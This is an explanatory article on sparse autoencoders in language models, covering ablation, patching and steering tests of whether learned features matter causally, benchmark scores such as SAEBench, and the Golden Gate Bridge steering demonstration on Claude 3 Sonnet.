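# Steering and circuit tests as evidence that learned features matter causally in language models

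## What does it mean for a learned feature to be causally meaningful?

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to explain what a neural network does by studying its internal workings. One of their main tools is the sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that breaks a language model's internal activity into a large set of features. Many look meaningful to people. For example, one feature becomes active on text about neuroscience and another on references to the Golden Gate Bridge. But a feature's activity can closely match the presence of a concept without affecting what the model writes. To test whether a feature has an effect, researchers change it while the model runs and observe the output.

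Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, divide interpretability work into three steps: splitting the network into parts, proposing what each part does, and checking the proposal. They say researchers have often treated the proposal as a conclusion.

### Tokens, layers and activations

A language model splits its input into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and turns each token into a vector, a list of numbers. It then passes the vectors through a stack of layers. GPT-2 small, an old model that researchers still use often because it takes little compute to run, has 12 layers and uses 768 numbers per token.

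In a transformer, the design behind most current language models, each layer computes an update to each token's vector and adds it to that vector. The running sum is called the residual stream. Within a layer, attention heads move information from one token's position to another's, and a block of neurons (the MLP) processes each position separately. An activation is the vector the model has computed for one token at one layer. After the last layer, the model converts the final activation into a score, or logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit makes that token more likely to come next.

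Reading an activation one neuron at a time mostly fails because neurons can be polysemantic, meaning that a single neuron responds to several different kinds of text. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a text on deep learning theory, gives the example of a neuron that fires for city names, date formats, programming-language tokens and proper names.

The usual explanation is superposition, in which the network stores more features than it has dimensions by giving each feature its own direction and letting the directions overlap a little. In *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022), Nelson Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to hold five features in two dimensions. When the features were active most of the time, the network kept the two most important and dropped the others. When each feature was rarely active, it could keep all five, with directions spaced like the corners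 of a pentagon.

The pentagon arrangement works as long as features rarely interfere with one another, which is why it matters that each is rarely active. Neighbouring corners of the pentagon lie 72 degrees apart. Suppose only the first feature is active, with value 1. Measuring the activation along each of the five directions gives 1 for that feature, 0.31 for its two neighbours and −0.81 for the two on the far side. A ReLU, which turns negative numbers into zero, removes the −0.81, and a small negative offset removes the 0.31. But if the first and third features are both active with value 1, the measurement is only 0.19 for the first and 0.62 for the second, which is inactive.

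*Mechanistic Interpretability for AI Safety* (2024), a review, compares a network in superposition to a compressed version of a larger network in which every neuron stands for a single concept. Polysemantic neurons don't prove that a network is in superposition, because a network with few features could also produce them by storing those features along directions that don't line up with its neurons. Sharkey and colleagues leave open whether superposition occurs in real models or is just a useful way to think about them.

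### How a sparse autoencoder finds and names features

If features are directions that outnumber the dimensions, an SAE is a way of looking for them. Researchers run the language model over a large body of text, save its activations at one layer, and train the SAE to rebuild each activation from a few features. Templeton, Conerly and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Monosemanticity*, applied the method to Claude 3 Sonnet, at the time Anthropic's medium-sized production model. In their version an encoder first computes a value for every feature i from the activation x:

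fᵢ(x) = ReLU(eᵢ · x + bᵢ)

The vector eᵢ and the offset bᵢ are learned numbers that determine when the feature switches on. A decoder then rebuilds the activation by adding up one direction per feature, each multiplied by that feature's value:

x̂ = c + Σᵢ fᵢ(x) dᵢ

Here dᵢ is the decoder direction of feature i, and c is a constant vector. Training adjusts all of these numbers to make the following loss as small as possible, on average over many activations:

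‖x − x̂‖² + λ Σᵢ fᵢ(x) ‖dᵢ‖

The first term measures the reconstruction error, the part of the activation that the SAE fails to rebuild. The second term penalizes every active feature, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty includes the length ‖dᵢ‖ because otherwise training could lower it by shrinking every fᵢ and lengthening every dᵢ to match, leaving just as many features active.

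The largest of the three dictionaries that Templeton and colleagues trained had about 34 million features. On average, fewer than 300 were active on any one token, and about 65% of the features were never active in a sample of ten million tokens. All three dictionaries accounted for at least 65% of the variance in the activations, so up to 35% could lie outside the features. The omitted part can matter a lot to the model's predictions. Sharkey and colleagues cite a test that replaced GPT-4's activations at one point with the output of a 16-million-feature SAE, which made the model's predictions as poor as those of a model trained with a tenth of the computing power.

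Neither term of the SAE's loss depends on how the language model uses the activations, so a direction that has no effect on later layers can lower the loss as much as one they depend on. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026) also point out in *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* that several different sparse decompositions of the same activations can score about equally well. The features of a well-trained SAE are therefore candidates for causally meaningful features, and their causal role has to be established separately.

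Training produces features as numbered directions without labels. To label one, a person or another language model reads the texts that activate it most strongly and writes down what they have in common. Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate how well the label fitted about a thousand activating examples for each of a few chosen features. The label fitted well where the feature was strongly active and more loosely where it was weakly active. The Golden Gate Bridge feature also responded to other bridges and monuments.

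Labels made this way are guesses based on correlation, and they depend on which texts the reader looked at. Sharkey and colleagues describe an experiment on the language model BERT in which annotators gave the same direction very different meanings when the examples came from different datasets. They add that top examples often suggest a plausible meaning even for an arbitrarily chosen direction.

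### Four kinds of test

Probing means training a simple classifier to read a concept from activations or feature values, without changing anything inside the model. In *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) recall that probing studies between 2016 and 2019 produced a long catalogue of information present in activations, and they urge care about what one can conclude from its presence.

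Ablation removes a feature's contribution. In the simplest form, the researcher subtracts fᵢ(x) dᵢ from the activation, leaves the other features and the reconstruction error unchanged, and runs the rest of the model. Some researchers set the feature to its average value instead of zero.

Patching replaces an internal value with the value from a run on another input. Sharkey and colleagues give the example of copying activations from a run on "the capital of Italy is" into a run on "the capital of France is". If the answer moves from Paris towards Rome, the patched values carry the difference between the two countries. The test can't reveal information the prompts share, such as the fact that the answer is a city.

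To steer a model, researchers push an activation x along a chosen direction dᵢ and then read what the model writes. For example, they can replace x with x + αdᵢ, where α is the steering coefficient, or fix a feature at a high value throughout a text.

### Five claims and the evidence for each

"This feature matters" can mean at least five things, and they need different evidence.

| Claim | Test that bears on it | What the test leaves open |
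|---|---|---|
| The feature responds to a concept | Probing, or checking which texts activate it | Whether later layers read the feature at all |
| Changing the feature changes the output | Steering, ablation or patching | Whether such changes happen when nobody intervenes |
| The feature is necessary for a behaviour | Ablation, or patching in a value from an input without the behaviour | Whether backup routes hid a real contribution |
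| The feature is sufficient for a behaviour | Patching the feature's value into an input that lacks the behaviour | Whether other features would do just as well |
| The model uses the feature in ordinary operation as its label says | Interventions within the feature's natural range, on varied text, with effects that the label predicts in advance | Whether the result holds on text outside the test |

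In *How to use and interpret activation patching* (2024), Heimersheim and Nanda call the two directions of patching in the table denoising and noising. In denoising, the researcher patches values from a clean prompt into a corrupted one to find which values are enough to restore a behaviour. Noising patches values from the corrupted prompt into the clean one to find which values the model needs to keep the behaviour.

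Joshi and colleagues sort the evidence using Judea Pearl's scheme. The weakest kind is association, which means that the feature and the concept occur together. Intervention is stronger because it shows that changing the feature changes the output on average over the tested prompts. The strongest claims are counterfactual, about what would have happened on one particular input. Joshi and colleagues count necessity as a counterfactual claim, because whether a feature is necessary depends on what one holds fixed while removing it. This standard is stricter than common practice, and they recommend running both noising and denoising as a practical step towards meeting it.

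They also annotated 186 claims from 50 interpretability papers and found that about half could be read as stronger than the evidence behind them. This figure is rough because it depends on a judgement about how readers interpret verbs like "encodes". But the typical error is easy to recognise. Researchers use a probe to find a concept in an activation, then write that the model represents the concept or computes with it.

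### A toy example

Take a model with two features, A and B. Both have the value 1 when a text is about dogs and 0 otherwise, and they are always active together. The model's score for the word "bark" is

score = 2A + 0B

A probe can predict the topic perfectly from either A or B. A probe given both can split its weight between them in any proportion and still make no mistakes, so its weights don't show which feature the model uses. Labelling doesn't distinguish the features either, because the same texts activate both and both would get the label "dogs".

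Intervening distinguishes A from B. On a text about dogs, ablating A lowers the score from 2 to 0, while ablating B leaves it at 2. On a text about something else, patching in A = 1 raises the score from 0 to 2, while patching in B = 1 leaves it at 0. So in this model, A is both necessary and sufficient for the score, and B is neither. No amount of ordinary text would have shown this, because the two features always occur together in it.

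A feature can also be sufficient without being necessary. Suppose a third feature C is active whenever A is, and the score is 2 × max(A, C). Ablating either A or C alone leaves the score at 2, because the other still supplies it, but ablating both drops the score to 0. A researcher who ablated features one at a time would wrongly conclude that neither matters.

### Partial effects in real models

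Real features tend to fall between A and B. In *From Correlation to Cause*, Munigety (2026) trained a small SAE of 1,024 features on GPT-2 small. The task was to complete sentences like "When Mary and Tom went to the shop, Tom gave a book to", where the right answer is Mary. For every name in the test, Munigety found a feature that was strongly active when that name was the right answer and much less active when it was the wrong one. Ablating one of these features cut the model's preference for the right name by about 0.7 logits, from about 3.7, and had almost no effect on sentences with other names. But the model still got 98% of the sentences right with fifteen such features ablated at once.

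Munigety concludes that the features contribute without being necessary, and that the model has other routes to the answer. The fifteen-feature result is less surprising than it sounds, since each feature mainly affects its own name, so only a few of the fifteen would matter in any one sentence. The single ablations already support the conclusion, because each removes only 0.7 of the 3.7 margin.

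The same experiment shows that a feature's selective response to a concept doesn't guarantee a large effect on the output. Across ten features, those that distinguished right from wrong names more sharply tended to have smaller effects (a correlation of −0.56). The feature for "Sid" was 321 times as active in the right role as in the wrong one, and ablating it caused a drop of 0.34 logits. For "Jane", the ratio was only 19, but the drop was 1.16 logits. Ten features from one small SAE on one task can't establish a general rule.

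Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Are Single-Token Sparse Autoencoder Features Causally Necessary?*, ran ablations on a much larger scale. They chose features tied to a single vocabulary item, which left little doubt about each feature's label. In 178 of 208 combinations of model, SAE and layer, ablating these features lowered the logit of their own token significantly more than ablating matched random features did. Cho and colleagues call this necessity, but it is a weaker result than the model losing the token, which often did not happen. The token's rank at that layer stayed within twice its original value in 96–98% of ablations for the LlamaScope family of SAEs, and in 62–71% for the GemmaScope family on Gemma 2 models. The two families belong to different language models, so the gap may come partly from the models.

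### Why a large effect can mislead

A weakness of interventions is that they can put the model in a state that no ordinary text produces, as ablating A while B stays active does in the toy example. This didn't distort the result there, but it can if the model contains mechanisms that only such states activate.

Suppose the score is really 2A + 10 × max(0, B − 2). In ordinary text B never goes above 1, so the second term is always zero and the model behaves exactly as before. Ablating B still changes nothing. But steering B up to 5 raises the score by 30, fifteen times the most that A ever contributes. Steering therefore changes the output in the direction that the label "dogs" suggests, even though B has no effect on the output in ordinary text.

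Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, build a small network in which this happens without any extreme values. It sorts inputs into two classes, and one of its units computes x₁ + x₂ − x₃ − x₄, with negative results set to zero. The first class consists of the inputs (1, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 1, 1, 0), and the second of (0, 0, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1, 1). The unit outputs zero for all four. A common way to turn one class into the other is to add the difference between the class averages, here (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5). Adding it to (0, 0, 1, 0) gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), for which the unit outputs 0.5. That unit alone flips the network's answer to the first class, which is the intended result.

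Grant and colleagues also measured how far several standard methods move activations away from their natural range. All of them did so to some degree, including replacing an activation with its SAE reconstruction. They note that some published experiments multiply feature values by as much as 15. Ablating a component by setting it to zero also takes the model outside its normal range by construction, according to *reward-lens* (2026), which describes a software library for studying reward models. Leaving that range is often harmless, because the difference may not affect later layers, but the output alone doesn't show whether it was harmless in a given case.

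It is hard to say how often this spoils real experiments, and the best evidence so far is mildly reassuring. In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) planted hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every test prompt, so the models behaved as before. They then used a method that searches for the direction that best produces a desired answer when patched. On a task of choosing between "he" and "she", 81–100% of the method's successes ran through the planted pathways when these were of the more visible kinds. Staying close to natural activations did not prevent this, since successes on that task that relied on a planted pathway tended to lie nearer to natural activations than the genuine ones.

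In the same models without planted pathways, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended on neurons working outside their normal range. This low rate doesn't rule out success through the wrong mechanism, because the check caught 80–94% of such cases when individual neurons left their normal range, but under 3% when each neuron stayed within its range and only the combination was unusual. Liu and Chen's interventions included strong steering, with the difference between class averages multiplied by up to 5, but none acted on SAE features, so the result may not apply to them.

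Joshi and colleagues describe a direction that reliably steers a model as a "control handle". Such a direction can be useful even if it works through a mechanism the model never uses on its own. Someone who only wants the model to refuse more requests may not care about the mechanism. It matters to someone who wants to read the feature to learn what the model is doing, because the feature may have no effect in ordinary operation.

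## Why do reviewers ask for more than interpretability scores?

Researchers who propose a new way to train SAEs usually support it with a few standard scores for the whole dictionary. These scores take little compute and don't require knowing in advance which features the language model contains. But none of them measures whether any particular feature has an effect.

### How the standard scores work

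Sparsity, usually written L0, is the average number of features active on a token. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activations that the SAE reconstructs. Researchers report the two together because an SAE that uses more features per token can reconstruct activations more accurately.

Explained variance takes no account of which directions the model relies on, so researchers also run the model on the rebuilt activations. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025), in *SAEBench*, define the resulting score as

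loss recovered = (H* − H₀) / (H_orig − H₀)

H_orig is the model's normal loss when predicting the next token. H* is the loss when the SAE's reconstruction replaces the activation, and H₀ is the loss when zeros replace it. A score of 1 means the reconstruction leaves the loss unchanged, and 0 means the loss is as high as it is with zeros.

Suppose the loss is 2.5 normally, 2.9 with the reconstruction and 10.5 with zeros. The reconstruction raises the loss by 0.4, which means that the model typically gives the correct next token about a third less probability. The score is still a nearly perfect 0.95, because zeros raise the loss by 8, twenty times as much.

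Automated interpretability scoring tests the feature labels. In Karvonen and colleagues' version it works as follows:

1. Pick 1,000 features that are active at least sometimes, and record their values on two million tokens of text, cut into passages of 128 tokens.
2. For each feature, show a language model the passages that activate it most, plus others sampled in proportion to how strongly they activate it. The activating tokens are marked, and the model writes a label.
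3. Put together 14 test passages: two of the most strongly activating, two sampled in proportion to activation and ten chosen at random. Shuffle them and leave out the markings.
4. Give a language model the label and the test passages, and have it predict which of them activate the feature. The score is the share of correct predictions.

If none of the ten random passages activates the feature, a judge that always answers "no" gets 10 out of 14 right, or 71%. Chanin's *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (2026) reports an average of 84% for a widely used SAE on Gemma 2 2B, a small open model from Google. That is less than halfway from 71% to a perfect score. Even a perfect score would only mean that the labels predict when features are active.

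### High scores without useful features

Karvonen and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with only one active feature per token could rebuild every activation perfectly, because each activation would have its own feature with a decoder direction that copies it. The SAE would have near-perfect sparsity and score 100% on both explained variance and loss recovered. But a sentence about Paris and a sentence about Rome would share no features, so nobody could use the SAE to find or change what they have in common.

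High explained variance is also weak evidence about the particular features a researcher interprets. The small SAE that Munigety trained on GPT-2 small explained 99.7% of the variance, but its fifteen name features explained only 31%.

Automated interpretability scores can be high even when the language model has learned nothing. *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) trained SAEs on Pythia, a family of open models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with their weights replaced by random numbers. The copies can't predict text, so their features can't be part of any learned behaviour. A language model wrote labels for 100 features from each SAE, then used each label to judge whether the tokens marked in a passage were the ones that activated the feature.

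The scores for the trained and random versions of the largest model overlapped, while the random versions of the smallest model scored lower than the trained one. As a control, Heap and colleagues gave the trained model a fresh random vector in place of each input token, so a repeated word got a different vector each time. The scores then dropped almost to chance.

The likely reason is that many features of the random models respond to only one token or a few. Random layers still represent different words differently, so an SAE can learn a feature for a particular word, and such a feature is easy to label and predict. In the trained models, features in later layers responded to a wider range of tokens, but that does not raise the score. Heap and colleagues accept that the SAEs may be describing the random models correctly, since those models preserve some of the structure of the text. The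 labels would then be accurate but would not show anything the model had learned.

Features of trained models can also lack causal effects. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) found that 14% of the features in a small test of a production SAE had no causal effect.

### What SAEBench found

SAEBench is a suite of eight metrics that Karvonen and colleagues built because developers were mostly judging new SAEs by how well they rebuild activations at a given sparsity. It includes that comparison and automated interpretability. Two more metrics, sparse probing and feature absorption, check how well single features match known concepts. The other four change features:

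- RAVEL tests whether changing one fact about a person or city leaves other facts alone.
- The unlearning metric suppresses features linked to dangerous biological knowledge and checks what else the model forgets.
- Spurious correlation removal and targeted probe perturbation ablate the features for a concept and measure the effect on probes.

Of these four, only RAVEL and unlearning measure changes in the language model's own answers. The two ablation metrics measure only the effect on the probes, which takes less computing time but can't show that the model relies on the features.

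Karvonen and colleagues trained over 200 SAEs of seven designs, with about 4,000 to 65,000 features each, on a middle layer of Gemma 2 2B and of Pythia 160M. SAEs that improved on the standard scores did not reliably improve on the other metrics. The clearest example is the Matryoshka SAE, in which nested subsets of the features must each rebuild the activation on their own. With fewer than 100 active features per token, it ranked fifth of the seven designs at rebuilding activations, but in the usual range of sparsity it did best on five of the eight metrics, including sparse probing, absorption and RAVEL.

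Larger dictionaries showed the same mismatch. As the number of features grew from 4,000 to 65,000, loss recovered and automated interpretability generally improved for every design, while feature absorption got worse, though only slightly for Matryoshka. A developer who looked only at the standard scores would have missed the worsening absorption. These results are for Gemma. On the smaller Pythia model, Matryoshka lost its advantage in removing spurious correlations.

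Karvonen and colleagues advise developers to train several SAEs of each design, with L0 between 20 and 200, and to compare them with baselines trained in the same way, because many of the metrics depend strongly on sparsity. Having more active features tends to improve loss recovered and RAVEL, while having fewer often makes features easier for people to interpret. If someone tested a new design at L0 = 150 and an old one at L0 = 50, the new one could seem better at RAVEL even if the designs were equally good. Karvonen and colleagues also advise against combining the metrics into one score, because the weights would be arbitrary.

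Chanin, who also worked on SAEBench, audited six of its metrics and recommends dropping the two that ablate features and test probes. With 500 features ablated at a time, both scores fell as the SAEs trained, which would imply that training makes an SAE worse. These are also two of the five metrics on which Matryoshka did best, so Matryoshka's result is weaker than it first appeared.

The remaining metrics are better at separating very different SAEs than similar ones. When Chanin ranked four SAEs of two different designs by each metric, the average correlation between the rankings was 0.44. For four variants of the Matryoshka design it was only 0.08, so the "best" variant depended largely on the choice of metric. Scoring the same SAE twice also gives slightly different results. For automated interpretability, Chanin estimates that two single scores must differ by about 0.016 before the difference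 is likely to be real.

### Do dictionaries with better labels steer better?

In *Does Higher Interpretability Imply Better Utility?*, Wang, Hu and colleagues (2026) tested whether interpretability scores from SAEBench predict how well an SAE's features steer a model. They trained 90 SAEs on three models (Gemma 2 2B, Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 3B), using five SAE designs and six levels of sparsity.

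To compute the steering score, Wang and colleagues steered the model with each of 100 labelled features per SAE while it answered ordinary instructions. A language model gave each answer three ratings from 0 to 2, for expressing the labelled concept, following the instruction and being fluent. The steering score is the harmonic mean of these ratings, so it is zero if any rating is zero. The researchers chose the steering coefficient using five instructions and measured the score on five others.

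They then checked all 4,005 pairs of SAEs to see whether the one with the higher interpretability score also steered better. It did in about 65% of pairs, where chance would give 50%. Kendall's rank correlation, which is roughly the share of pairs where it did minus the share where it didn't, was 0.298 (95% confidence interval 0.16 to 0.42).

Sparsity may explain much of this modest link. Among SAEs with about 50 active features per token, the correlation was 0.54. It fell to 0.18 at 160 and 320 active features, and was slightly negative at 520 and 820. Averaged over groups of SAEs with equal sparsity, the correlation was 0.17, and the confidence interval included zero.

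Wang and colleagues next looked for features that steer well by amplifying one feature at a time and measuring how much this changed the model's confidence in its most likely next token. Steering with the features that changed it most raised the average score from 0.13 to 0.33 on Gemma 2 2B, and more than doubled it on the other two models. Some of the gain may come from trying several groups of features for each SAE and keeping the group that steered best. With these features, the correlation between interpretability and steering fell to 0.08, indistinguishable from zero.

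The study compares whole dictionaries, so it doesn't show whether a well-labelled feature steers better than a badly labelled one in the same dictionary. Labels also affect both scores. If a label is wrong, the judge will not find the labelled concept in the steered text, even if the feature changed the text a lot. This should make the two scores correlate more strongly, so the weak correlation is more striking. Good labels may still help in practice. According to *Steering LLMs?* (2026), SAE steering can perform about as well as LoRA, a common fine-tuning method, if researchers select and label the features carefully.

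### What reviews and published protocols ask for

Complaints that researchers claim too much for SAE features go back to at least 2024, when *EIS XIII* argued that Anthropic had oversold its SAE research with sweeping statements about interpretable and highly abstract features. The critique adds that peer review normally limits this kind of problem.

In a public review on PREreview, a site for reviews of preprints, reviewers asked for stronger evidence from *InterPLM*, which describes an SAE for a protein language model. Such a model works with sequences of amino acids instead of words. *InterPLM* had steered the model with a feature for regularly repeating glycine, one of the amino acids. The reviewers pointed out that this pattern is easy to read directly from the sequence, and asked how steering might work in a harder case, such as generating proteins from the kinase family. They also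 asked whether features for functional sites change in related proteins that lack the function, which would help show whether a feature tracks function or only similarity between proteins. This is a single review of a biology preprint, so it can't show how common such requests are.

Published protocols are more systematic. Munigety recommends writing down before the experiment what would count as success or failure, and repeating interventions on different kinds of text. When Munigety repeated them with new names, new content words and reworded sentences, the features' effects weakened considerably, even where the features were still active at the right times. So a label that correctly predicts when a feature is active in new text may not predict the feature's effect there.

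*Case Study*, which applies a validity checklist to SAE features, argues that the evidence for feature labels is often circular. If someone labels a feature "deception" because deceptive texts activate it, those same texts can't confirm the label. The checklist includes tests of whether the feature stays inactive on sarcasm and fiction, and whether ablating it leaves unrelated abilities intact. Most SAE features receive the lowest rating, "proposed", and the strongest come close to "causally suggestive".

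That judgement somewhat understates the ablation evidence, which the checklist describes as missing for most features. Cho and colleagues provide some, but only for features tied to single tokens. It is much harder to predict what ablating a "deception" feature should do.

### The case for basic research

Reviewers have good reasons not to demand a practical benefit from every paper about features. A description of a model can be correct even if nobody can use it yet. Karvonen and colleagues kept tasks in SAEBench on which simpler methods beat SAEs, and included feature absorption mainly to diagnose what goes wrong in a dictionary. They also note that studying features by hand can give researchers insights that no score captures. Wang and colleagues expect readable feature descriptions to help with work such as filtering training data, despite the weak link between interpretability and steering.

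Results on practical tests can also be misleading about an SAE's quality. Wang and colleagues more than doubled the steering scores by choosing different features, without retraining any SAEs. A reviewer who had seen only the first scores might have blamed the SAEs when the problem was the choice of features.

These arguments are about usefulness, though, and they don't remove the need for causal evidence. A paper that only describes which texts activate a feature can rely on labels tested on new text. Researchers who claim that the model uses the feature need to intervene on it, whether or not the result has any application. On a small model, this can take little time and computing power. Munigety ran all the experiments on GPT-2 small, including the patching and ablation, in about twenty minutes without a graphics processor.

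## What did the Golden Gate demonstration show?

In the best-known steering experiment with SAE features, Templeton and colleagues fixed one feature of Claude 3 Sonnet at ten times the highest value it reached in ordinary text, and the model began to describe itself as the Golden Gate Bridge. Anthropic published the work on 21 May 2024 and released a steered version of the model to the public two days later.

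### Finding the bridge feature

Templeton and colleagues trained three dictionaries, with about 1, 4 and 34 million features, on the residual stream halfway through the model. They chose the middle layer because they expected abstract features there. The share of features that were never active in the test sample rose with dictionary size, from about 2% in the smallest to 35% in the next and 65% in the largest. The largest therefore had only about 12 million working features.

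The researchers could not read through 12 million features, so they used prompts to search for relevant ones. They gave the model the words "The Golden Gate Bridge" and listed the features most active on "Bridge". The strongest was feature 31,164,353 of the largest dictionary, and the texts that activated it most were almost all about the bridge. The next four features responded to the word "bridge" in several languages, phrases containing "Golden Gate", the word "Bridge" in the names of particular bridges, and famous landmarks.

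Searching with a picture of the bridge led to the same feature, even though the researchers had trained the dictionary only on text. They first discarded features that were also active on a picture of Taylor Swift, because some features are active on almost any image. They also tried the first sentence of the Wikipedia article on the bridge in languages including Chinese, Japanese, Russian and Greek. In every example they show, the bridge feature had the highest average value of any feature.

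To check specificity, meaning whether the text is about the bridge when the feature is active, Templeton and colleagues had Claude 3 Opus rate examples from 0 (irrelevant) to 3 (the label cleanly identifies the text). The examples with the strongest activations fit the label well. Sensitivity is whether the feature is active whenever the text is about the bridge. They found this much harder to measure and offer the Wikipedia sentences as a basic check. Those sentences all name the bridge, so they don't test whether the feature also responds to indirect references.

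### How clamping works

Clamping a feature means holding it at a chosen value whatever the text. Call the bridge feature j and the chosen value v. In the notation used earlier for the SAE, the procedure for each token is:

1. Encode the activation x to get every feature value fᵢ(x), and decode these values to get the reconstruction x̂.
2. Save the reconstruction error, r = x − x̂.
3. Decode again with feature j fixed at v: x̂′ = c + v dⱼ + Σ fᵢ(x) dᵢ, where the sum leaves out feature j.
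4. Add the error back, x′ = x̂′ + r, and run the remaining layers on x′.

Since x̂′ and x̂ differ only in the term for feature j, everything else cancels:

x′ = x + (v − fⱼ(x)) dⱼ

Clamping therefore changes the layer's activation only along one direction. Where the feature is inactive, clamping adds v dⱼ. The other features drop out of the formula, and a researcher could just as easily add a direction found by a different method.

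Templeton and colleagues give v as a multiple of the feature's maximum, the highest value it reached on the SAE's training data. Louapre (2025), in *The Eiffel Tower Llama*, tried to reproduce the demonstration on Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, with an Eiffel Tower feature whose maximum was 4.77. Clamping this feature to ten times its maximum, or 47.7, would add 47.7 dⱼ on a token where it is inactive and 43.7 dⱼ on a token where it already has the value 4. The feature is normally active on only about one token in 14,000, but clamping would hold it at 47.7 on every token, including words like "the".

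Templeton and colleagues usually had to clamp a feature outside its natural activation range to get interesting results, and they mostly tried values between −10 and 10 times its maximum. At around 100 times the maximum, the model typically broke down and might repeat one token forever. They suspect that values above the natural range are necessary because related features are normally active together, while clamping raises only one of them.

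Llama stayed coherent only at much smaller multiples of the feature's maximum. Louapre got repetitive gibberish almost every time the coefficient went above 20, and the best value was 8.5, less than twice the maximum. That was already about half the length of a typical activation at that layer, so ten times the maximum, 47.7, would have been nearly three times the typical length. Steering at ten times a feature's maximum can therefore be modest in one model and overwhelming in another. Louapre couldn't explain why Claude stayed coherent at such multiples. One possibility is that the bridge feature's maximum was small compared with Claude's activations.

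### What the steered model wrote

When someone asks Claude about its physical form, it normally answers that it is an AI and has none. With the bridge feature set to ten times its maximum, it answered that it was the Golden Gate Bridge and that its physical form was "the iconic bridge itself", according to Anthropic's summary of the research. A feature for transit infrastructure had a subtler effect. When the researchers asked for the best way to get to a grocery store down the street, the model's advice changed from walking to walking across the bridge.

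The public version, Golden Gate Claude, was online for 24 hours. In examples from Anthropic's announcement, the model suggested driving across the bridge and paying the toll when asked how to spend $10, and it wrote a love story about a car that longed to cross the bridge on a foggy day. In *Golden Gate Claude*, the software developer Simon Willison describes asking it to name a pet pelican. Its first suggestion was "Golden Gate", for the bird's "striking orange color and beautiful suspension cables".

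Anthropic stressed that it had not given the model hidden instructions or trained it further, and called the intervention "a precise, surgical change" to the model's activations. That description is fair, because the intervention moves activations along a single direction. The effect on the answers was much less precise, since the model mentioned the bridge in most of them whether or not it was relevant.

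### What the demonstration establishes

The experiment shows that the feature's decoder direction can make the model talk about the bridge. It also tests the label, because Templeton and colleagues labelled the feature from texts that activate it, then found the matching effect on prompts where the feature was inactive.

"Scaling Monosemanticity" calls its steering results compelling evidence that the labels match how the model uses the features. Anthropic's summary also concludes that the features are probably a faithful part of how the model represents the world and uses those representations. Steering alone can't support these conclusions, because the Golden Gate Bridge feature was set to ten times its maximum activation, and at that strength it may affect the output through a route the model doesn't normally use.

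Templeton and colleagues are more cautious when they discuss limitations. In 2024 they wrote that their training objective was only a proxy and that they couldn't tell whether it captured what they cared about. When they posted the paper to arXiv in May 2026, they wrote in the abstract that "we lack rigorous methods for evaluating whether our features faithfully capture model computations".

### What it leaves open

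It is unknown whether the bridge feature is necessary for anything, because the evidence for its causal role comes from amplifying it. If someone ablated it, the features for "Golden Gate" phrases and for bridge names would still be active and might be enough for the model to write about the bridge normally.

The same paper also reports ablations of other features. For the prompt "The capital of the state where Kobe Bryant played basketball is", Templeton and colleagues ablated each active feature in turn and measured how much the model's preference for Sacramento over Albany fell. The five features with the largest effects represented Kobe Bryant, California, capitals, Los Angeles and the Lakers, Bryant's team. When they asked about the team's biggest rival instead, the California and Los Angeles features had little effect, as expected. This is better evidence than the bridge demonstration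 that the model ordinarily uses these features, because the ablations remove them at the values they have in the text. But the researchers call the example somewhat cherry-picked and say they found nothing as informative on some other prompts.

The Kobe Bryant prompt also shows that a feature's activity is a poor guide to its effect. The Lakers feature was only the 70th most active on the prompt, and the California feature was the 97th. Only three of the ten most active features were among the ten with the largest effects.

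Even the largest dictionary is far from complete. Claude 3 Sonnet could list all the London boroughs, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. What counts as one feature also depends on the dictionary's size. A single San Francisco feature in the smallest dictionary corresponds to two features in the next and eleven in the largest.

One successful feature also doesn't show how features typically behave. In *When the Coffee Feature Activates on Coffins*, Ronge, Maier and Eberhardt (2026) repeated the basic steps with public SAEs for Llama 3.1. They found interpretable features and could steer with them, but the results were sensitive to layer, steering strength and context, and features with similar themes were hard to tell apart. Their experiments can't show that Claude's features were equally fragile.

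In *Look Before You Steer*, Khan, Channawar and colleagues (2026) measured how often steering fails to make a model refuse more requests. They selected features that were more active on safety-related prompts than on neutral text and that measurably shifted the model's output. A feature failed if steering with coefficients of up to 20 never raised the refusal rate by at least 10 percentage points. On Gemma 2 2B, 12 of 100 features at layer 20 failed. On the larger Gemma 2 9B, 46 of 100 failed at layer 36, near the end of the model, but only 2 of 75 at layer 20. On Llama 3.1 8B, none of 300 failed. Some of the failures may not be real, because the keyword check used to count refusals caught only 57.5% of refusals. However, features selected without first checking that they affect the output would probably fail more often.

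The demonstration also can't show that SAE features steer better than other methods. In a small comparison in an appendix, Templeton and colleagues tested seven features that had steered successfully against rival directions for the same concepts. They built each rival direction by subtracting the average activation on texts without the concept from the average on texts with it, using about as many examples as it had taken to find the feature, usually one or two. The feature did better in five cases and about equally well in the other two. But the comparison included only features that had already worked, so it left out any concept on which only the rival would have succeeded. The researchers say that simple directions built from more examples might do as well as features or better.

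A plain instruction may be the best way to make a model keep mentioning a landmark. Louapre told an unsteered Llama to mention the Eiffel Tower in every answer, then compared it with the steered one on a 0-to-2 scale from AxBench, a benchmark of steering methods. The instructed model scored 1.67 and the steered one 0.44. Holding the feature at a fixed value worked better than adding its direction, but steering with eight Eiffel Tower features was hardly better than steering with one.

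### Casper's criticism and the replies

In *EIS XIII*, published the day the paper came out, AI safety researcher Stephen Casper praised the experiments but called them "streetlight demos". The name comes from the joke about a man who looks for his keys under the streetlight because that is where he can see. The researchers looked for features that seemed interpretable, then demonstrated the edits those features made possible. This doesn't show that they could have made an edit somebody else asked for.

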